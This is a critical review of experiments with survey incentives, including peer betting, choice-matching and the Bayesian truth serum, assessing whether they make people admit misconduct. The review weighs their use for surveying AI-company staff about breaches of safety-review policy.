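Baillon and colleagues rule out seeing the past rate as the cause because students who saw it without a bet did not admit significantly more than students who didn't see it. But the results do not exclude an effect as large as that of betting. In week 1, showing the rate may have raised "at least once" admissions by 4 or 5 points, with intervals running from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 12. A better test would compare the betting students directly with those who saw only the past rate, but the paper does this for response times and not for admissions.

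In a rough comparison based on the published estimates, the betting students admitted about 6 points more than the past-rate students in week 1, a gap that could easily be chance. In week 2 the gap was about 8 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 100. Taking both weeks together, the bet probably made some difference beyond showing the rate.

The two arms also differed in their instructions. Students in the betting arm read that remembering their experiences more accurately could improve their bonus. They also read an example in which someone recalls standing too close in a queue, reasons that other people probably did the same, and expects to gain by answering "True". Students in the other arms read neither passage. Some of the extra admissions could come from the advice or the example rather than the money, although Baillon and colleagues write that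 the arms differed only in incentives. Adding a few sentences to a survey would be cheaper for an employer than offering a bet, but this experiment can't show whether the sentences alone would be enough.

A more awkward problem is that students could have profited from answering "True" whatever they had done. The researchers expected people to admit more when betting than in an ordinary survey, and the week 1 prices came from an ordinary survey. A student who expected the same would have done best to answer "True" to everything. Going by the published rates, that would have won about 17p over the eight "at least once" statements.

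Few students are likely to have worked this out, because the instructions did not mention that the earlier group had received a flat fee. The week 2 result is better evidence against the objection. By then the price was based on the answers of other students who had been betting, so there was no longer an obvious under-count to exploit, and answering "True" throughout would have lost about 18p. Admission rates were still 8 or 9 points higher among the betting students than among those on a flat fee.

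Week 2 doesn't rule out another possibility, that students who didn't make the effort to think let the price guide their answers. In the ball experiment, people who skipped the counting picked the left box about as often as its price implied, so at a price of 60%, roughly 60% of them picked it. The theory also allows for this, as one of the ways people who make no effort can all behave consistently.

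A similar effect in the Covid-19 survey would produce much the same pattern as candour. On the "at least once" statements, the average price was 9 or 10 points above the admission rate among students paid a flat fee, and admissions among the betting students rose to about the price. On the "at least twice" statements, the price was close to the flat-fee group's rate or below it, and admissions hardly changed.

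The answers to individual statements are evidence against this explanation, at least in its simple form. In week 1, 71% of betting students reported being in a shop where staff wore no masks, against a price of 54%, and 44% reported sitting too close to someone in a restaurant, café or bar, against a price of 58%. If students had merely followed the price, their answers would not have differed so much from it in both directions, though with only 52 students in the group some of the difference must be chance. A future experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning groups different prices for the same statement. If the groups with higher prices answered "True" more often, that would show that the price was influencing the admission rate.

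### One lapse or two

Baillon and colleagues attribute the weak results for "at least twice" to stigma. To limit the discomfort of answering "True", they had worded all the statements so that other people were partly responsible, as when somebody else steps into the lift. Someone to whom this has happened twice finds it harder to blame others, so the discomfort is greater and the incentive from the bet no longer outweighs it.

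If the researchers are right, it is bad news for surveys about safety policy. An employee who ran a model before the review was complete did so herself, and admitting that is surely harder than admitting to sharing a lift twice. But the evidence for their explanation is thin, because they did not measure stigma or test whether the effects in the two versions differed. The intervals for "at least twice" reach as high as 10 points, so the bet could have worked about equally well in both.

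The main analysis also covers only the "at least once" statements, because a graph of the results had suggested a difference for those and not for the other version. Choosing what to analyse after seeing the results tends to exaggerate effects. The simple average gain over both versions and both weeks is about 6 points.

None of these comparisons shows who told the truth. Baillon and colleagues chose conduct they couldn't observe, reasoning that people who expect a check may answer differently. That concern is fair, but the dice game described earlier shows that researchers can record misconduct and ask about it afterwards. Running a dice game that included peer betting among the ways of asking would show whether the extra admissions came from people who had cheated.

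The paper's abstract describes the experiment more confidently than it did in an earlier version. *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024), the earlier version, claims in its abstract only that the second study "demonstrates feasibility in a natural setting". The 2025 abstract states that the study shows the bet motivating people to reveal mildly stigmatising answers. The evidence supports more than the first claim but less than the second. The survey was feasible, and the bet (or something that came with it) changed what students were willing to say about a single lapse.

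### Experiments with choice-matching and Bayesian markets

*Truth-Telling Incentives for Unverifiable Questions Using Choice-Matching*, a master's thesis (Arienti, 2020), also tested incentives on questions about Covid-19 conduct. It used the scheme of Cvitanić and colleagues, with forecasts of other people's answers as the second task. The survey went out in late April 2020 through students at Erasmus University Rotterdam and social media. A control group read a request to answer truthfully. The other group read an explanation of the scoring and was told that the three highest scorers would each receive €10.

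When asked how strictly they had stayed at home, people given choice-matching were 16.9 percentage points more likely than those paid a flat fee to say that they had gone out for essentials, work, exercise or to walk a pet (interval 3.9 to 29.9 points). This was the laxest answer anyone gave. The next option, which nobody in either group chose, covered visiting friends or family, attending social gatherings and travelling out of town. The incentives had no significant effect on answers about washing hands or having symptoms, although Arienti had expected franker answers there too.

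Arienti takes the result on staying at home as a sign that choice-matching might encourage people to confess to misconduct. This is doubtful, partly because admitting to going to work or buying food during a lockdown is hardly confessing to misconduct. The survey also had about ten questions, counting the linked ones about health as one. Even if the incentives had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance of a significant difference on at least one of ten independent questions.

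Drop-out is a more serious problem. About 113 people in each group started the survey, and 107 finished it in the control group but only 67 in the choice-matching group. Those 67 were no longer a random half of the sample. For example, 70% of them had jobs, compared with 60% in the control group, and people with jobs have more reason to say that they went out to work.

Arienti suggests that people may have left because the instructions were longer, because they disliked competing, or because the survey asked for an email address so that winners could get their prize. Giving the address was optional, but some may not have realised this. The last possibility matters most for a company, because if employees with something to hide quit when asked for an email address, the incentive drives away the people whose answers the surveyor needs.

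Choice-matching has had a more careful trial on a harmless topic, in the Warsaw survey about solar panels mentioned earlier. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (Zawojska and Krawczyk, 2026) reports that people assigned to a version with choice-matching said they would pay significantly more than those assigned to an ordinary version without incentives. The incentive evidently changed answers, but whether it made them more honest is harder to judge than with an embarrassing question, because people may have reasons to err in either direction. Someone who wants the panels may exaggerate to get the project approved, or name a low figure if they think it will set their own tax bill.

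Zawojska and Krawczyk also checked the papers that had cited Cvitanić and colleagues by March 2026, and they list earlier uses of the method. Researchers have applied it to scientists' views on how the pandemic disrupted their work, investors' beliefs about sustainable funds, and shoppers' preferences for cottage pies. The closest to a survey of rule-breaking is a 2025 study by Oedingen and colleagues on whether patients take their medication as prescribed. Patients may be embarrassed to admit that they don't, but admitting it does not normally put their jobs at risk.

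In *Eliciting Preferences and Private Information*, Xu ran an experiment on how truthful Baillon's Bayesian markets make people. Xu used participants' bid and ask prices to look for shirking, speculation and errors in how they revised their beliefs. The same weaknesses complicate the Covid-19 results, where a "True" might reflect a memory, a gamble or no thought at all.

### From students to employees

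Parts of Baillon and colleagues' method would work in a company. Their Covid-19 survey, including the instructions, took under four minutes on average in most of the betting groups. About two-thirds of the betting students rated their instructions very clear, compared with 93% of students on a flat fee who rated theirs very clear, but only two of the 213 betting students rated them unclear. An AI developer's technical staff should manage at least as well. Employees on one team, with the same deadlines and reviewers, may also learn more about each other from their own conduct than students scattered across the UK could.

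But the students had much less to fear. They were answering strangers who could not discipline them, and they took the survey once, with no particular reason to know the other participants. The payments were also small. At a stake of £1, with the beliefs used in the earlier examples, a true admission is worth about 13p more than a false denial. If the payment persuaded some students to answer "True", their discomfort can't have exceeded their dislike of lying by much more than 13p. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond if they feared losing their jobs and the stake were thousands of times larger.

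The conduct was also common, with between 12% and 88% of the betting students in week 1 answering "True" to each "at least once" statement. Baillon and colleagues deliberately avoided rarer conduct. After week 0, they decided against a version asking about three or more occasions because so few people had answered "True" that a handful of extra "True" answers would push the rate above the price, and students might answer "True" just to exploit this. They dropped a ninth statement, about physical contact with someone who had come from abroad, when only 2% said it applied to them.

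Surveys about serious breaches of safety policy would often involve prices that low. At a price of 2% and a stake of $100, an employee who answers "yes" can lose at most $2 and could in principle win up to $98. Some employees who had kept the rule might take that bet on a whim, and with breaches this rare, a few false admissions could outnumber the true ones.

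## The Bayesian truth serum: how it scores answers and how it fared in experiments

Peer betting requires setting a price, and a badly chosen price can make a false answer the better bet. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, had already proposed a method that needs no price. Respondents answer the question and predict how everyone else will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents collectively predicted.

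Researchers have tested this method more often than peer betting, with mixed results. It made people more honest about coin flips and which brand names they recognised. But in *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025), people surveyed with it admitted to fewer embarrassing opinions than people on ordinary pay.

### How the score works

In the safety-review survey, each employee would answer "yes" or "no" and then estimate what percentage of colleagues will say "yes". The employee's score has two parts. The first, the information score, depends on the answer:

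information score = ln(actual share giving that answer ÷ average predicted share)

The natural logarithm, ln, is zero when the two shares are equal, positive when the answer is more common than predicted, and negative when it is rarer. The average is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n predictions. A single prediction of 0% would make this average zero and the score infinite, so the surveyor has to rule such predictions out.

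The second part rewards accurate forecasts. For each possible answer, the surveyor takes ln(the employee's predicted share ÷ the actual share), multiplies it by the actual share, and adds up the results. A perfect forecast scores zero and any other forecast scores less. The surveyor can multiply this part by a constant, α, to give it more or less weight. When α is 1, everyone's scores add up to zero, so one employee can gain points only if others lose them.

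Suppose that employees have the same beliefs as in the peer-betting example. Those who broke the rule predict that 36.4% will say "yes", and those who kept it predict 27.3%. Of 100 employees, 36 say "yes". The geometric means of the predictions, which needn't add up to 100%, are 30.25% for "yes" and 69.31% for "no". Everyone who said "yes" gets an information score of ln(36 ÷ 30.25), or +0.174, and everyone who said "no" gets ln(64 ÷ 69.31), or −0.080. Those who said "yes" lose almost nothing for their predictions, which were nearly perfect, while those who said "no" lose another 0.018 for theirs.

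All 64 employees who truthfully said they kept the rule score below zero. The method rewards honesty only on average, across all the results an employee thinks possible before the answers come in. In a large company where everyone else is honest, each employee should expect these information scores.

| | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | +0.099 | −0.112 |
| Kept the rule | −0.208 | +0.019 |

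### Why honesty should pay

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the reasoning with a question about exaggerating deductions on a tax return. People who have done it expect it to be more common than people who haven't. Someone who has done it knows that those who haven't will make lower predictions, so she expects the average prediction to be lower than her own. Since her own prediction is her best guess at the actual rate, she expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. Someone who has never done it expects the same of "no", and neither has to believe that most people are like them.

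This makes truth-telling a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, though not the only one. The result assumes, as in peer betting, that employees share a starting belief, expect everyone else to be honest and belong to a large group. The surveyor doesn't need to know the starting belief, but employees must forecast like perfect statisticians, so that everyone who gives the same answer makes the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real respondents meet these conditions. They write that a belief formed before considering one's own preference "probably has little psychological reality", and that people who agree still make quite different predictions.

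The truth serum has an advantage over peer betting when many people habitually deny what they did, because employees predict how colleagues will answer rather than what those colleagues have done. Suppose everyone expects 70% of those who broke the rule to deny it. With peer betting at a price of 30% and a stake of $100, an honest "yes" would lose about $19 on average, unless the surveyor had anticipated the extent of denial and lowered the price. With the truth serum, the predictions fall along with the admissions. An employee who broke the rule expects 10.9% of her colleagues to say "yes", and one who kept it expects 8.2%. The rule-breaker's honest "yes" still scores +0.099 on average, against −0.020 for a false "no".

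Telling the truth still has an advantage, though a smaller one than before. That advantage must be worth enough money to outweigh the stigma and career harm of the admission, which the score does not include.

### What respondents are told

Most surveys that use the truth serum don't show respondents any of this. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, told participants that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, that it would score their answers, and that the top third would get a bonus. Neville and Williams adapted this text and added that the work had appeared in the journal *Science*. Frank and colleagues withheld the formula in case people exploited it. Weaver and Prelec likewise thought the details might encourage people to game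 the system, and also that they might confuse them.

With the formula hidden, people might answer more honestly because they respond to honest answers really paying better, or because they think an algorithm will catch them if they lie. Weaver and Prelec describe an older technique, the "bogus pipeline", that relies entirely on the second effect. Researchers connect participants to a machine that resembles a lie detector and falsely tell them that it works. This often makes people answer more truthfully, but Weaver and Prelec consider the deception ethically objectionable.

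Unlike the fake machine, the truth serum calculates a real score. But the score can't establish whether a particular person lied, since the 64 honest employees got negative scores. An employer who told staff that the algorithm would determine how truthfully they answered would be overstating what it can do. Technical staff at an AI developer could discover this by looking up the formula. If the announcement is what makes people honest, it might not work on them for long.

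### Quizzes with invented names

To test whether the payments matter, Weaver and Prelec needed questions on which they could detect false answers. They gave people lists of items such as brands, historical figures and scientific terms, and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items were made up, including a film called *School for Dogs*. Anyone who claimed to recognise a made-up item was boasting, careless or mistaken.

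In the first experiment, 133 people took the quiz in laboratories at two universities. The researchers told the truth-serum groups that a published scoring method rewarded honesty and that the top third of scorers would each earn $25. They asked the ordinary-pay groups to be honest and paid $25 each to a random third. Some participants under each scheme also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

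In the second experiment, 117 students took a similar quiz online. Those in the truth-serum groups earned or lost money on every item in proportion to their answer's information score, and after each answer they saw what both "recognise" and "don't recognise" would have paid. The others got a flat 25 cents an item. The extra reward for claiming recognition was now 25 cents. The table shows the percentage of invented items that people claimed to recognise.

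| | Ordinary pay | Ordinary pay, plus reward for claiming | Truth serum | Truth serum, plus reward for claiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

People in the truth-serum groups recognised nearly as many of the real items as those who received only ordinary pay, so they hadn't simply become reluctant to say they recognised anything.

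The first experiment can't separate the effect of the payments from that of the announcement, because nobody saw a score until the end. The second gives some evidence that the payments mattered. Among students who had both the truth serum and the reward for claiming, false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 items, as the students saw what such claims cost them. Weaver and Prelec found no such trend among students with the truth serum alone, who had no financial reason to exaggerate.

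A third experiment removed the announcement. Weaver and Prelec told 27 people only that they would earn money based on their own answers and those of earlier participants. They didn't mention honesty or ask for predictions, and they based the payments on scores from the second experiment. Over the whole quiz, these people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% among those on ordinary pay and 13% among students who had read about the truth serum. But they made fewer false claims as the quiz went on. In the last quarter, their rate was the lowest of the three groups, although only the difference from ordinary pay was statistically significant.

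Nobody had told these 27 people that honesty paid, so they must have learned it from the payments. This is the best evidence that the score itself can change answers. But they had 60 items to learn from, and an employee answering a single question about safety reviews gets no practice. A surveyor couldn't safely provide practice by showing what each answer earns, because employees could then choose answers by what they earn instead of by what they remember.

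People also learned from the payments that honesty earned more, but only because most of the group answered honestly. Weaver and Prelec calculated the scores that people in the first experiment would have received if they had been paid only to claim recognition, without the truth serum. Falsely claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored +0.23, and honestly denying it only +0.08, because false claims were more common than the group had predicted. In a workplace survey, the score could likewise reward denial if more employees denied breaches than their colleagues predicted.

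Weaver and Prelec found that, with enough questions, low total scores could help identify untruthful respondents. Among students given only the truth serum, the correlation between total score and the share of invented items claimed was −0.60. The researchers suggest that dropping the three lowest scorers might improve the data. An employer would have less basis for using scores this way, because a safety survey has no invented items to confirm the suspicion. With only a few questions, many low scorers would be honest people whose answers were less common than predicted.

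Two further experiments compared the truth serum with other ways of asking. In one, 70 people took the quiz with a reward of 15 cents for each item they said they recognised. Those given the truth serum claimed to recognise 21% of the invented items, while those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52%. Every participant got either the truth serum or the oath, so the experiment doesn't show whether the oath helped.

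In the other, 114 people voted on whether each participant should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical, presumably because generosity then cost them nothing. Adding the truth serum to the hypothetical vote brought support down to 47%, or 50% among people who had practised with it first. The groups were small, but the truth serum seems to have removed most of the exaggeration.

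The lies in all these experiments were mild, about being knowledgeable or generous. Weaver and Prelec warn that even large payments may not be enough for questions about stigmatised behaviour. Payment also makes anonymity harder to keep, as it does in peer betting, and they suggest that protecting anonymity may do more for candour than the truth serum would.

### Coins, dice and the threat of an algorithm

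Frank and colleagues ran much larger experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In the first, people in the United States flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one person had lied, but honest reports would average about 50% heads. The 2,032 people on ordinary pay reported 57%, while the 1,822 who had read about the truth-telling algorithm, and could win 50 cents by scoring in the top third, reported 53%. If people lied only by reporting tails as heads, the truth serum reduced the share of tails misreported from about 14% to about 6%.

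The announcement seems a more likely cause of this improvement than the score. Participants didn't see scores while they were reporting their flips, and the theory gives them no reason to be honest about a coin. Everyone knows that coins are fair, so getting a tail isn't evidence that other people got tails. Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also predicted more heads from others. They take this as support for the theory's main assumption, but it may only mean that people who cheat expect others to cheat too.

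A second experiment used dice to compare the announcement alone with the announcement plus visible scores. Participants rolled a die five times and earned a cent for each point they reported. The 1,050 people on ordinary pay reported far too many high rolls. The 1,010 who read the announcement, and the 947 who also saw the current score beside each option, reported rolls closer to an even spread, though still too high. Seeing the scores made no significant difference to the spread of individual rolls.

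Frank and colleagues concede that, when the scores are hidden, the improvement may come only from the threat of an algorithm that measures honesty, which they compare to the threat of an angry god. Higher pay doesn't explain the improvement, because raising the pay of additional control groups to match the truth-serum groups' expected earnings did not make them more honest.

Their last experiment had no correct answer to compare with. They asked 1,904 people to name their own price, from 10 cents to $1, for taking a quiz on US state capitals, and paid them what they asked. Fewer people asked for the full dollar with the truth serum. When the scores were visible, a new cluster of people also asked for 80 cents. Frank and colleagues think the answers became more honest and thoughtful, but people might equally have chosen 80 cents because they saw a high score next to it.

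### Embarrassing opinions

Tests using claims about coins and brand names don't show whether the truth serum helps people say something that reflects badly on them. Neville and Williams tested this in a registered report, a study whose hypotheses and methods reviewers approve before data collection. They recruited 877 people through Prolific from six English-speaking countries and randomly assigned them to three arms. All participants answered ten questions in two sittings about two days apart, and earned a base payment of 50p per sitting. After each question, they predicted how other participants would answer.

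- The ordinary-pay arm (295 people) got only the base payment.
- The truth-serum arm (289 people) read about the algorithm and learned that the top half in each sitting would earn a bonus of 50p. They received any bonuses at the end.
- The interim-payment arm (293 people) had the same bonuses but received the first one before the second sitting.

Neville and Williams hoped the interim payment would help participants believe in the method and trust that the bonus would arrive. In earlier studies that found little effect, researchers had often suggested that participants doubted one or the other.

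The questions asked how far people agreed with statements that most would hesitate to endorse in public. Four were about inequality between groups, including "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". Three were about whether society now disadvantages men, and three were about older people, such as whether doctors spend too much time treating those who are sick. Answers ran from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 10 to 50, with higher totals meaning more agreement with the undesirable view. Neville and Williams couldn't observe anyone's true opinions, so they took a higher total to mean a more truthful answer, in line with Höglinger and Jann's more-is-better assumption.

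Totals were lower with the truth serum. They averaged 25.0 in the ordinary-pay arm, 23.1 in the truth-serum arm and 22.9 in the interim-payment arm, which also used the truth serum. Together, the two truth-serum arms were 0.36 standard deviations below ordinary pay (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.49). Neville and Williams had registered a test only for an increase, so the formal result was simply that their hypothesis failed. But they also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypothesis that the truth serum made some difference, in either direction, predicted the data about 25,000 times better than the hypothesis that it made none.

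The interim payment had almost no effect. The two truth-serum arms differed by 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.17 lower to 0.11 higher, and the Bayes factor favoured no difference by about ten to one. But this was a weak test of the idea, because the analysis combined answers from both sittings and participants had finished the first before the payment arrived.

Neville and Williams offer two explanations for the lower totals. The first is that the truth serum didn't work, either because participants tried harder to look good when they knew their answers would be scrutinised, or because a bonus of 50p per sitting was too small to make up for the discomfort of an honest answer. The second is that it did work, and the researchers misjudged which answers were honest. In a young and well-educated sample, agreeing that younger people are more productive at work may be the conventional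 answer, and people who thought more carefully may have disagreed. The response times offer little support for the second explanation. People in the truth-serum arm took longer than those on ordinary pay in the first sitting, but people in the interim-payment arm did not, and there was no significant difference overall.

They are also unsure why the interim payment failed. Two days may have been too long to wait, or participants may have trusted the researchers already. Some participants were evidently confused, since only 76% of the interim-payment arm correctly answered a question about what share of participants could earn a bonus, compared with 96% of the truth-serum arm.

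The first explanation would also fit the coin flips. People who believe that an algorithm is judging them may try to make a good impression. They would then report fewer heads, which is the honest thing to do, but they would also disagree with statements about inferior groups, whether or not they meant it. No experiment has tested this directly, but it would be a serious problem for a safety survey, where "no" is the answer that makes a good impression.

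The reversal itself may not be reliable. The arms differed significantly on only four of the ten statements. On three of them, people with the truth serum gave more respectable answers. On the fourth, that men are not particularly discriminated against, the difference was in the direction Neville and Williams had predicted. The differences are also oddly large. For the statement about younger people's productivity, a test comparing the arms' medians gave a statistic of 452, when the highest possible value for 877 people, each counted once, is 877.

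It is hard to see why a paragraph about an algorithm would change one opinion so much and not affect six others. A mix-up in recording a few items could produce this pattern. Neville and Williams don't suggest that this happened, but their data are public, so other researchers can check. The other six statements, including all four about inequality between groups, showed no significant difference, so the truth serum did not make people noticeably readier to admit to those views.

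### Results on other subjects

Neville and Williams point out that theirs is the second registered report to find no benefit. The first, *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (Schoenegger and Verheyen, 2022), repeated a study from *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge* (Schoenegger, 2021). In the original study, Schoenegger found that the truth serum changed people's answers to philosophical questions and proposed that researchers adopt it. The repeat study found no significant difference from ordinary pay.

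They planned for 700 participants in the UK, who rated seven statements on subjects such as torture, modesty and determinism. Besides the ordinary-pay and truth-serum arms, they included one arm with the same chance of a bonus but no truth serum, and another with predictions but no bonus. They found weak evidence that making predictions by itself changes people's answers. In earlier studies where only the truth-serum group made predictions, the predictions might therefore have caused the effect. This problem doesn't affect the results of Neville and Williams, because all their participants made predictions.

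Schoenegger and Verheyen count their result as evidence against any effect above 0.1 on a measure called Cramér's V, a conventional threshold for a "small" effect. Their sample was probably too small to support this. The sample-size calculation converts 0.1 into 0.245 on a different scale, but the two scales are the same when a study compares two groups. The study could therefore have missed effects more than twice as large as those it set out to exclude. It also had no true answers to check responses against, and it asked about determinism, a subject on which most people can give their views without embarrassment.

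Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), in *Incentives in surveys*, tested the truth serum in a large survey on health and well-being. They deliberately biased some answers by using defaults, meaning answers already selected when the question appears. They couldn't check how happy or healthy anyone really was, but they could measure how far the defaults shifted the answers. Without defaults, the data were good and the truth serum made no difference. With defaults, it reduced the bias in answers about well-being by getting people to put in more effort, but it had no effect on answers about health. Like the ball experiment with peer betting, this suggests that such payments can counter laziness, but it doesn't show that they can overcome fear or shame.

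Researchers have also used the truth serum in surveys about misconduct, including one that asked psychologists about their research practices. In 2014, Loughran, Paternoster and Thomas applied it to the self-reports that criminologists use to study whether the threat of punishment deters crime. Neville and Williams cite both studies as the source of a common view that the method can make people more candid on sensitive subjects. But researchers usually can't check self-reports of offending, so they would need the same more-is-better assumption as Neville and Williams to treat even a clear rise in admissions as evidence of candour.

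The truth serum has therefore worked best where researchers could check for lies, at least in aggregate, but those lies were about trivial things. On embarrassing subjects, nobody has been able to check the answers, and the most careful test found no increase in candour.

### Truth serum or peer betting

A surveyor can explain peer betting in full. Employees who know the price and the final yes-rate can work out their own winnings and check that the surveyor has paid them correctly. To check a truth-serum score, they would need everyone's predictions and would have to calculate logarithms. In practice they have to take the surveyor's word that honest answers earn more, which is hard for employees who already suspect that management can see their answers. Weaver and Prelec expect practice with the method to matter more when questions are deeply personal or people have strong reasons to lie.

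However, employees who trust the surveyor have less to work out, because they have no announced price to judge. There is also no price to influence people who haven't thought about their answer, as one may have done in the Covid-19 survey.

The truth serum takes longer because of the predictions. A yes-or-no question requires one extra number, but Neville and Williams's participants had to divide 100% among five possible answers ten times. Weaver and Prelec note that, in theory, a small random group could make the predictions for everyone. The rest would then answer an ordinary survey, and the surveyor could score them immediately.

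The cost is also easier to control than under peer betting, where widespread denial can be expensive for the surveyor. A truth-serum bonus for the top half of scorers costs the same whatever people answer, so employees can't collude to raise the total payout. But the contest changes the incentive slightly, because the theory shows that honesty gives the highest average score, which isn't quite the same as the best chance of finishing in the top half.

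Small groups are less of a problem than the theory suggests. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, the difference in score between claiming and not claiming to recognise an item stayed fairly stable as the number of respondents grew from ten to about three dozen. But the answers in that experiment were mostly common ones, and serious breaches of safety policy should be rare, so the result may not apply to them.

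For rare breaches, the truth serum gives a stronger incentive than peer betting because it scores ratios instead of differences. If employees predict that 1% will say "yes" and 2% do, each "yes" earns +0.69, the same as if they had predicted 20% and 40% said it. Under peer betting at a stake of $100, the first gap would be worth $1 and the second $20. But ratios also make the score erratic when numbers are small. In a company of 1,000 where ten people truthfully admit a breach, ten careless or false admissions would double the rate, and the people who made them would also get the higher score.

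## Surveys that asked professionals about their own misconduct

The experiments described so far tested incentives on conduct that was unlikely to get anyone fired. Surveys of scientists are closer to a safety survey, because they ask about conduct, such as falsifying data, that could end a career. In one survey of more than 2,000 American psychologists, a version of the truth serum raised admissions of some practices by several percentage points. That survey became better known for its much higher estimates of misconduct, but those relied on respondents' guesses about their colleagues and are far less trustworthy.

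### Two thousand psychologists

For *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) e-mailed a survey to 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities. Of these, 2,155 (36%) responded, though a third of them did not finish. Respondents answered anonymous questions about ten "questionable research practices", most of which are ways of running or reporting a study that can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The tenth was falsifying data, which is clearly misconduct.

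For each practice, respondents said whether they had ever engaged in it. They also estimated what percentage of other psychologists had done so, and what percentage of those would admit it. Anyone who admitted a practice then judged whether it had been defensible.

The researchers couldn't pay individuals for truthful answers without knowing who they were, so they gave the money to charity. People in the truth-serum group chose one of five charities and read that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were. They also read that an algorithm published in *Science* would judge their truthfulness, and got a link to the article. The scores did determine the donations. The control group read only that the researchers would make a donation on each respondent's behalf. John and colleagues hoped that people would be more reluctant to lie if lying could reduce a donation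 to charity.

The table shows the percentage of each group who admitted each practice. The last column is the average defensibility rating, from 0 ("no") to 2 ("yes"), among people in both groups who admitted it.

| Practice | Control | Truth serum | Defensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving some outcome measures out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% | 1.84 |
| Checking whether results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data | 55.9% | 58.0% | 1.79 |
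| Leaving some experimental conditions out of a paper | 27.7% | 27.4% | 1.77 |
| Stopping data collection early because the hoped-for result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% | 1.76 |
| Rounding a p-value of, say, .054 down to .05 | 22.0% | 23.3% | 1.68 |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | 1.66 |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how that changed the results | 38.2% | 43.4% | 1.61 |
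| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% | 1.50 |
| Claiming that factors such as gender made no difference, without being sure | 3.0% | 4.5% | 1.32 |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.16 |

Nine of the ten admission rates were higher with the truth serum, but only two of the increases remained statistically significant after John and colleagues corrected for making ten comparisons. Those two were in admissions of stopping data collection early, which rose by 6.9 percentage points, and of claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding, which rose by 8 points. The average admission rate, excluding falsification, rose from 33.0% to 36.6%.

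Forecasting can't explain the difference, because both groups estimated what their colleagues had done. But the truth-serum group also got a stronger request for honesty, and John and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of this request from the effect of the donation. They treat the higher rates as more truthful, assuming that more admissions mean more honest answers. The later registered report on embarrassing opinions found the opposite effect, so announcing a truth-telling algorithm doesn't reliably move answers in the same direction.

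### The least defensible practices

John and colleagues emphasise that the incentive had a greater effect on practices that respondents considered less defensible. The odds of admitting falsification (the number of people who admitted it for each person who didn't) were 2.75 times as high with the truth serum as without it, while the odds of admitting to leaving out measures were only 1.14 times as high. If the pattern is real, the incentive would help safety surveys most with the breaches that people most want to hide.

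However, the pattern depends heavily on falsification. Without falsification, the relationship between the odds and the defensibility ratings is weaker and could be chance. The pattern also disappears if the increases are measured in percentage points, and a rank correlation calculated from the table is then almost zero. A ratio is a reasonable measure for rare acts, since few people have anything to admit, but it makes a handful of answers look important.

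Very few people admitted falsification, the gravest act in the survey. Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues (2017) obtained the American control group's data and report, in *Questionable research practices among italian research psychologists*, that three of its 495 members admitted falsifying data. The published significance tests imply that about 1,000 people in the truth-serum group answered each question, so about 17 of them admitted it, compared with six expected at the control group's rate. The apparent effect therefore comes from about eleven people, and the difference was not statistically significant.

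Some of those admissions could be mistakes. John and colleagues found that people who admitted a rare practice had usually admitted the more common ones too. This suggests that most of them meant it, although someone who clicked "yes" to every question would produce the same pattern. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the survey in Italy without the truth serum, and five of 220 people admitted falsifying data. One of the five called it defensible and another "possibly" defensible. Those two may have had unusual views, or they may have misread the question.

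Surveys also give different estimates of how common serious misconduct is. *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master’s Theses* (2026) cites estimates for researchers ranging from 2% to 8%. With so few admissions, a survey would need a very large sample to show whether an incentive had changed the rate.

### Estimates built from guesses about colleagues

Some people will have concealed what they did even with the incentive, so John and colleagues used respondents' opinions of their colleagues to estimate how much was missing. For each practice they calculated three figures:

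- the admission rate
- the average estimate of how many psychologists had engaged in the practice
- the admission rate divided by the share of offenders whom respondents expected to admit it.

They then combined the three into a geometric mean.

In a later survey, *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia*, Van de Schoot, Winter and colleagues (2021) asked 198 doctoral students at a Dutch university about gift authorship, the practice of listing someone who contributed nothing as an author. Of the students, 31.3% admitted having done it. On average, they estimated that 40.5% of colleagues in their department had done it and that 42.4% of those would admit it. Dividing 31.3% by 0.424 gives a third estimate of how common the practice is, 73.8%. The geometric mean of the three figures is 45.4%, nearly one and a half times the admission rate.

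The correction has a much larger effect on rare practices. For falsifying data, John and colleagues' combined estimate was 9%, although only 1.7% of the truth-serum group had admitted it. The other two figures must have averaged about 20% to produce 9%, so most of the estimate came from what psychologists suspected of one another.

Some readers mistook these estimates for admissions. *Negativland*, a 2013 editorial, describes 67% of the respondents as guilty of selectively reporting studies that worked. The 67% figure was the combined estimate, whereas 50% of the truth-serum group had admitted the practice. A Dutch newspaper reported in a headline that one psychologist in ten falsifies research data.

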